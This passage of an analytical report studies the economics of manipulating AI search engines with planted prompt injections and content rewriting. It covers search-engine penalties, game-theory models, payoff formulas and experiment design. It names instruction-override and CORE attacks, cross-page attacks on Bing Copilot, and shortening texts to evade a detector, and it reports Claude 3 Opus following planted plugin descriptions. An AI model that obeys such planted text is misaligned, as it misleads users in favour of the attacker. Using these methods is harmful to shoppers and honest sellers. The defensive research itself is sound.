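Bing warned in 2024 that planted instructions could lead to demotion or delisting, in a rule quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they now have a separate section on prompt injection, which covers attempts to interfere with the language models behind Bing and Copilot. Microsoft previously called machine-generated content malicious, but now objects to large volumes of it without quality control.

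A seller that breaks these rules can lose its place in Google's or Bing's results, but it does not automatically lose its place in other engines. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages outside Google's top 50, so a page that Google demotes might remain visible in ChatGPT.

### Documented penalties

Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Reviewers can impose a penalty called a manual action, which lowers the site's ranking or removes it from the results. The site's owner receives a notice and can ask Google to reconsider. Anyone can report a suspected violation, including a rival earbud maker who finds white text in a page's source code.

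The best-documented penalties are for violating Google's site reputation policy, which covers outside content that a well-known site hosts mainly because the site's reputation helps the content rank. This matters for AI search because Liu's group found that engines cite posts on popular platforms much sooner than posts on obscure sites. Google gives a casino advertisement on a medical site as an example of a violation, but it exempts press-release services and sites built for users' own posts. Press releases can still break Google's separate rule on links that pass ranking credit.

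In May 2024, Google began imposing manual actions under its site reputation abuse policy. About a week later, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had lifted some of them after the sites removed their coupon pages or hid them from search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that in January 2025, a German search for coupon codes that had shown many news websites no longer had third-party content near the top. It describes manual actions as the probable cause.

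The penalty now also depends on where the searcher is. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer demote pages for searchers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead rank those pages separately from the rest of the site, without presuming that they match its quality. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* cites a Reuters report that Google made the change to settle a European Commission investigation. Site owners in the area also get faster answers to appeals, more detailed reasons and access to outside dispute resolution. The need to give detailed reasons favours detectors that can explain their flags, as SCI-Defense tries to do.

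These cases show that Google imposes penalties when it can see the offending pages in ordinary results. They can't show how often sellers who use hidden text or planted instructions get caught, because none of the cases involved either. A planted instruction leaves less visible evidence, especially if it works.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft has deployed protections in Copilot against "Summarize with AI" links and continues to add more. These protections can stop a link from changing an assistant's memory, but a company whose link fails keeps its search ranking. They therefore deter promoters much less than delisting would.

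## Modelling the manipulator as a competitor with costs

A seller who manipulates an AI search engine competes with other sellers who can do the same. The seller also pays for the edit and risks a penalty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe all of this. Researchers applied it to competition for search rankings years before language models began to rank pages.

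### Publishers who compete for first place

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, define a publishers' game as follows.

- The players are n publishers with one page each.
- A publisher's strategy is the content of its page, written as a vector like the ones in dense retrieval.
- The ranking rule gives publisher i a probability r_i of coming first, which depends on all the pages.
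- The payoff is this probability minus the cost of departing from the page that the publisher would have preferred to write.

In symbols, the payoff is

u_i = r_i(x) − λ × d(x_i, x0_i)

where x is the full set of pages, x_i is the publisher's page, x0_i is its original page, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and λ sets the price of changing the page. For an earbud maker, λ could cover the writing time and the customers who dislike the edited text.

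A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of pages in which no publisher can raise its payoff by changing only its own page. Search engines have traditionally followed the probability ranking principle, which puts the page most likely to be relevant first. In the model, the page closest to the query ranks first, and pages at equal distance share first place. Madmon's group proves that the game can have no pure Nash equilibrium under this rule. Suppose two sellers start at 0 on a line, the query is at 1, and moving a page costs 0.6 times the square of the distance.

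1. If both stay at 0, each comes first half the time and earns 0.5.
2. One seller moves to 0.1, always comes first and earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.994.
3. The other moves to 0.2 and earns 0.976, and the two keep overtaking each other.
4. If both reach 1, each earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so one of them does better by returning to 0.
5. The seller left at 1 earns 0.4. It can retreat to 0.5, still come first and earn 0.85, but then the other seller can overtake it again.

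An attack tuned to today's rival pages therefore goes out of date even if the engine never changes. Madmon's group also studied gentler ranking rules. Under a linear rule, which turns differences in relevance into chances of coming first, publishers who keep making profitable changes one at a time always reach an equilibrium. Under a softmax rule, which favours more relevant pages without guaranteeing them first place, publishers' changes can cycle, but in simulations they nearly always settled. Users were better off with the softmax rule than with the traditional rule.

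According to Madmon and colleagues, Ben Basat and colleagues had already shown in 2015 and 2017 that the traditional rule lowers overall welfare and that some randomness in the ranking can raise it. Kurland and Tennenholtz argued in 2022 that engines should choose a ranking rule partly for its long-term effect on what people publish.

Publishers who don't know the ranking rule can copy pages that have already won. In a repeated game that Raifer and colleagues studied in 2017, publishers gradually made their pages resemble the previous winners. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes this copying as a minimax-regret equilibrium, in which each publisher picks the page that minimizes its largest possible regret compared with the best choice in hindsight. But in Tamber and Lin's tests, a copied passage rarely ranked first while the original was still in the collection.

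A seller usually wants one page to rank for several queries. In *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024), each publisher divides a page's attention among the queries, in shares that add up to at most 1, and its payoff is the number of queries for which it ranks first. Suppose two sellers compete for three queries, such as "running earbuds", "sweatproof earbuds" and "secure-fit earbuds", and more attention always earns a higher score. One seller must then hold at most one of the three first places. That seller can always change its page to win two, because its rival's two smallest shares add up to at most two thirds, which leaves it enough attention to exceed both. No equilibrium exists, so a seller who targets a whole topic also faces rivals who keep changing their pages.

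These models assume that publishers know more than an earbud maker does. Madmon's group assumes that publishers know what users want, which it considers reasonable in a niche market with a few specialised publishers. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) also assumes that publishers know the ranking function, so that wrong guesses about it don't obscure the effect of the ranking rule.

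Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, removed that second assumption. Their competitors were language models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In each game, they all started with the same short document and rewrote it over several rounds for one query. After each round they saw how the documents ranked, but not the scores or the ranking function. The researchers trained some models on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked rewrites, and report that these consistently beat models given only instructions, including on rankers not used in training. The rankers were three dense encoders and BM25, so the results apply to retrieval and don't show how document authors would adapt to an LLM ranker. Unlike a seller on the open web, the competitors also saw rival documents and got quick feedback on every draft.

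### When several sellers plant instructions

Nestaas and colleagues tested what happens when rival sellers use the same attack. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four listings, and planted instructions in none, some or all of the listings. They report that a seller gained by planting instructions however many rivals had already done so. But when several sellers did it, all of them got fewer recommendations than when nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone.

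The table gives an example with invented numbers. Two earbud makers would each earn 1,000 if the engine recommended them for every relevant question, and planting text costs 20. Each has a 50% chance of being recommended if neither plants text and a 30% chance if both do. If only one does, its chance is 80% and the other's is 20%. The first number in each cell is seller A's profit and the second is seller B's.

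| | B leaves its page alone | B plants text |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its page alone | 500, 500 | 200, 780 |
| A plants text | 780, 200 | 280, 280 |

Seller A earns more by planting text whether B plants text (280 against 200) or not (780 against 500), and the same is true of B. Both therefore plant text and earn 280 each, though they would each have earned 500 if neither had.

Suppose a competitor caught planting text faces a penalty of 5,000. Planting text against an honest rival gains 280, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5.6%. Against a rival who also plants text, the gain is only 80 and the limit falls to 1.6%. If the chance is between 1.6% and 5.6%, the stable result is that exactly one of the two plants text. Even modest enforcement could therefore prevent an arms race without deterring every attacker.

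The dilemma also depends on the model. Claude 3 Opus, which the group used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several planted texts. If one more planted text makes the engine refuse, the seller who adds it gains nothing. The group saw something similar with plugins, the add-on tools a chatbot can call. Claude 3 Opus chose a neutral news plugin by default but switched to a competitor when that competitor's description contained planted text. When several descriptions contained planted text, it went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

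Sellers who meet repeatedly might avoid the dilemma by punishing each other. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers who decide in every period whether to attack. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 sets how much next period's profit counts today. Suppose that each seller stays honest until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. With the payoffs in the table, honesty is worth 500 / (1 − δ), and attacking now is worth 780 + 280 × δ / (1 − δ). Honesty wins if

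δ ≥ (780 − 500) / (780 − 280) = 0.56

so sellers who care enough about future profits can keep a truce.

Hu's most surprising result is that a defence that lowers the attack success rate can make attacks more attractive. A simplified calculation with the same elements shows how. Two sellers split a market worth 1 equally unless an attack succeeds. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, users lose trust, the market shrinks by half, and the sellers split what remains. Each attack costs 0.02.

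| Attack success rate | Smallest δ that keeps both sellers honest |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.57 |

In this model, a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 30% makes a truce between the sellers harder to keep. At 90%, a war between them would do so much damage that the threat of it deters attacks. At 30%, that threat is a weaker deterrent, and a single attack is still profitable. An attack becomes unprofitable only at a success rate of 4% or less.

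Such a truce requires sellers to be able to monitor each other. Hu assumes that each seller sees whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real sellers see only indirect signs such as rankings, citations and traffic. For an earbud maker, even the set of rivals is uncertain, because many of the pages that ChatGPT retrieves appear in only one run out of 20. Tacit cooperation looks more plausible between two large brands than among hundreds of small shops.

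### Gains as more sellers adopt a method

Ordinary rewriting also leads to competition. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods that contain no planted instructions, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language. It has more than 1,900 queries in six areas, three for product recommendations and three for question answering. In the product tests, a language model usually reads ten descriptions and recommends five. The researchers counted how many places a rewritten page gained in the answer's citation order.

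With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only three of 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant gain. The best method, adding a summary for language models at the top of the page, raised retail products by 0.36 places on average. It moved 26% of products up and 13% down, and left 61% where they were. Moving an unedited retail product to the top of the list that the model reads raised it by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method gave a significant gain.

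The group then varied the adoption rate, the share of sellers using the same method, from one in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when everyone had adopted the method. That final result is partly arithmetic, because ten products always fill the same ten places, so their average place can't improve. The earlier decline is more informative because it shows early adopters losing their advantage as others copy them. Adopters also push their rivals down. If one seller in ten moves up by 0.36 places, the other nine move down by an average of 0.04 places each.

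A larger test measured the harm to sellers who do nothing. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b five pages per query and calculated each page's share of the answer by counting the words that cite it, with more weight on earlier sentences. An unedited page had a share of 20.0% when no rival had rewritten its page. The share averaged 18.0% across tests with zero to four rewritten rivals, which implies about 17.5% when there was at least one.

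Pages rewritten in a single style usually still did better than unedited pages, but their share of the answer also fell as more rivals rewrote their pages. Once all four rivals had done so, a page rewritten in a single style had a smaller share than an unedited page had at the start. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller has a reason to rewrite, but they may gain nothing collectively if all of them do.

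The group's own method held up best when rivals also rewrote their pages. A small language model reads all five pages and picks a combination of 15 rewriting styles. This gave the page 32.6% of the answer when no rivals were rewritten and 29.9% on average over all adoption levels. The researchers admit that their method uses more information than the others, but say that a seller can easily inspect its competitors on a search results page. Chen and Koudas's data contradict this for ChatGPT, because most of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. The test also had no retrieval stage. A score for faithfulness to the original page fell from 8.3 to 4.9, but the score doesn't distinguish invented facts from true additions, so the drop doesn't prove that the rewritten pages contained falsehoods.

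### One promoter's expected payoff

These pieces fit into a formula for a single promoter:

expected payoff = V × Δp − C − D × F

V is the profit from being recommended for every relevant question while the text is online. Δp is the added chance of a recommendation, C the cost of the edit, D the chance of being caught and penalised, and F the cost of the penalty. The attack pays while

D < (V × Δp − C) / F

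Suppose V is 1,000, C is 20 and F is 5,000. The penalty is five times the prize because an established earbud maker could also lose the customers it gets through ordinary search. For Δp, the table uses the end-to-end success rates that Yin and colleagues measured with BM25 for products that started in tenth place. Those products could not reach the generator before the edit, so Δp equals the whole success rate.

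| | Instruction override | CORE, arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a recommendation | 12% | 48% |
| Expected gain after the cost of the edit | 100 | 460 |
| Pays while the chance of a penalty is below | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Same, if the page is in the candidate set for one query in ten: expected gain after cost | −8 | 28 |
| Pays while the chance of a penalty is below | never | 0.56% |

The last two rows matter most for a small seller. If the engine retrieves the page for only one relevant query in ten, the override loses money even with no risk of detection, and CORE breaks even only if it is penalized in no more than about one in 180 attempts. With no risk of detection, the override breaks even if the page is in the candidate set for at least 16.7% of relevant queries, and CORE does so at 4.2%. Those rows assume that the edit never brings the page into a search that previously missed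 it. This is probably fair for an override but too strict for CORE, whose text repeats the query. If CORE also succeeded in 2% of those other searches, its break-even penalty rate would rise from 0.56% to 0.92%.

Doubling the invented penalty halves the limits. Doubling the invented prize raises them from 2.0% to 4.4%, from 9.2% to 18.8%, and from 0.56% to 1.52%. The smallest limit grows the most proportionally because the cost of the edit used up a large part of the original gain. The formula assumes the promoter keeps the full gain even when caught. If detection also removes the gain, the limits of 2.0% and 9.2% fall to 1.95% and 8.4%.

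An operator could also remove the gain without a penalty. The fine-tuned guard in Yin's study caught about 95% of attacked pages. If the engine ignored every page the guard flagged, CORE's expected payoff would be 0.05 × 480 − 20 = 4, which leaves little reason to attack. But the 95% rate is for attacks the guard had seen in training. Automatic penalties would also hurt honest sellers. With a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the rate SCI-Defense reached on honest texts, an honest seller would lose 60 on average to a penalty of 5,000, three times the cost of the edit.

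The formula still compares an attack with doing nothing, although the seller could also improve its page honestly. If honest rewriting costs the same and adds a chance Δh with no risk of a penalty, the attack is better only while

D < V × (Δp − Δh) / F

If an honest rewrite of the same page succeeded 30% of the time, CORE's limit would drop from 9.2% to 3.6%, and the override would be the worse choice even if nobody detected it. Yin's group did not measure honest rewriting in its pipeline, so Δh for those products is unknown.

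An operator can also use this comparison by making honest improvement more rewarding. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models a platform and its content creators as players in a repeated game. The platform rewards facts that a page's sources support and penalises suspected manipulation. In the simulations, creators wrote more substantive pages, the engine gave better answers, and creators' exposure stayed within five points of its previous level in all nine settings. The model has a single platform and one group of creators, so it doesn't show what happens when a creator can turn to a competing engine.

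### A faithful experiment

An experiment that measures Δp for a realistic seller needs the following features.

1. The attacker edits pages that belong to one owner. Planting text in every weak candidate produced the collapse in nDCG@10 that Qian's group reported, but a seller has no access to its rivals' pages.
2. The attacker knows a topic and some typical customer questions, and the experimenter keeps the test queries secret. CORE's argument style survived retrieval so well partly because it could repeat the exact query. Li's group, whose attacker did not know the query, barely managed to promote a document.
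3. The attacker does not see the candidate set. It may use public search results or build its own small index, as a real seller could. CORE and the method of Sourirajan and colleagues both read every rival page, so their results are upper limits.
4. The target pages come from all ranks and include pages that the search does not return. Yin's group chose products just below the generator's cut-off and Kim's group chose pages above it, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the ranker helps an edited page.
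5. The experimenter rebuilds the index after each edit. For products in tenth place, Yin's frozen-context test overstated the override's success almost threefold.
6. A language model rewrites each question into several queries, and the experimenter repeats this step, because the queries differ between runs. Most AI search products rewrite queries, but Yin's pipeline used the shopper's exact words.
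7. The number of sellers who use the method varies. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends adoption rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with separate measurements for adopters and for the sellers who did nothing.
8. A detector checks the pages, and the attacker knows that it exists and can adapt. Merely shortening CORE's texts let most of the attacks that still worked escape SCI-Defense.
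9. The same pages also receive an ordinary rewrite without planted instructions. In Nimase's benchmark, a plain rewrite sometimes beat text tuned on the wrong ranker.

The web collection Kim's group built would be a reasonable start, since it has many more competing pages than a list of ten products. The experimenter would need to add real shops and product reviews, because the nine research datasets behind it mostly don't represent shopping. A language model that rewrites the queries could copy the habits Chen and Koudas measured, such as adding the current year.

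Such an experiment also needs more trials than most published ones, because a typical page has a low chance of being recommended. If an edit raises that chance from 2% to 4%, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,140 searches with each version of the page. Testing both versions on the same searches would reduce that number somewhat. Yin's group used 200 queries for each retriever and starting rank, which was enough for its much higher success rates.

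The results should include the share of searches at each stage, as in Yin's study, so that readers can insert their own V, C and F. A single success rate measured only on targets in the candidate set would hide the difference between a seller who is often retrieved and one who almost never is.

### Attackers with other motives

Nestaas and colleagues note that an attacker's motive can be economic or ideological. The formula applies to both, but its values differ so much between them that a result for sellers can mislead a defender who is worried about other attackers.

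| Attacker | What it gains | What a penalty costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Established seller | Sales of a real product | Existing search traffic and reputation |
| Marketing agency | A client's fee | Perhaps the client; the client's site takes the penalty |
| Fraudster with disposable sites | Money from victims before the site disappears | A new domain and some copied pages |
| Propagandist | Repetition of a claim | An account or a site, often easy to replace |
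| Saboteur | A rival's loss | Little, if the text is on a site that nobody can link to the saboteur |

Suppose a replacement site costs a fraudster 50 and the other values stay the same. The instruction override earns 120 − 20 − 50 = 50 even if the operator catches every page after the manipulation has succeeded. If the page is in the candidate set for one query in ten, CORE is profitable as long as the chance of being caught stays below 56%, compared with 0.56% for the established seller. Penalties do little to deter this attacker, so the operator has to stop the page before it reaches an answer.

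Disposable sites have a weakness, however, because engines in tests by Liu's group were slow to cite little-known sites, if they cited them at all. If a new site enters the candidate set for only 2% of relevant queries, CORE's expected gain is 9.6, which doesn't cover the cost of the edit. A fraudster can spread that cost over many queries or use someone else's reputation by posting on a popular platform, whose moderators then become part of the defence.

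A seller can also try to protect its main site from the penalty by planting text that promotes it on a disposable site. On Bing Copilot, attacks from another page succeeded at most 25% of the time, but 80% of the successful ones produced an answer that did not mention the page with the planted text, so the seller could deny any connection. However, the engine has to retrieve both pages. If it retrieves each for one query in ten, independently, it retrieves both for one query in a hundred, and the expected payoff is 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 − 20 = −17.5. The tactic makes more sense for a brand whose main page the engine already retrieves for most questions.

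Propagandists can choose questions that few other pages address, which are easier to influence, as Liu's group showed in tests with an invented concept. They also gain when an answer repeats their claim without a link, and may keep gaining for some days after their page is deleted, because an engine can go on citing it. The experiment described above would underestimate these attackers if it counted only product recommendations. It would need to record whether the false claim appears in the answer, and for how long.
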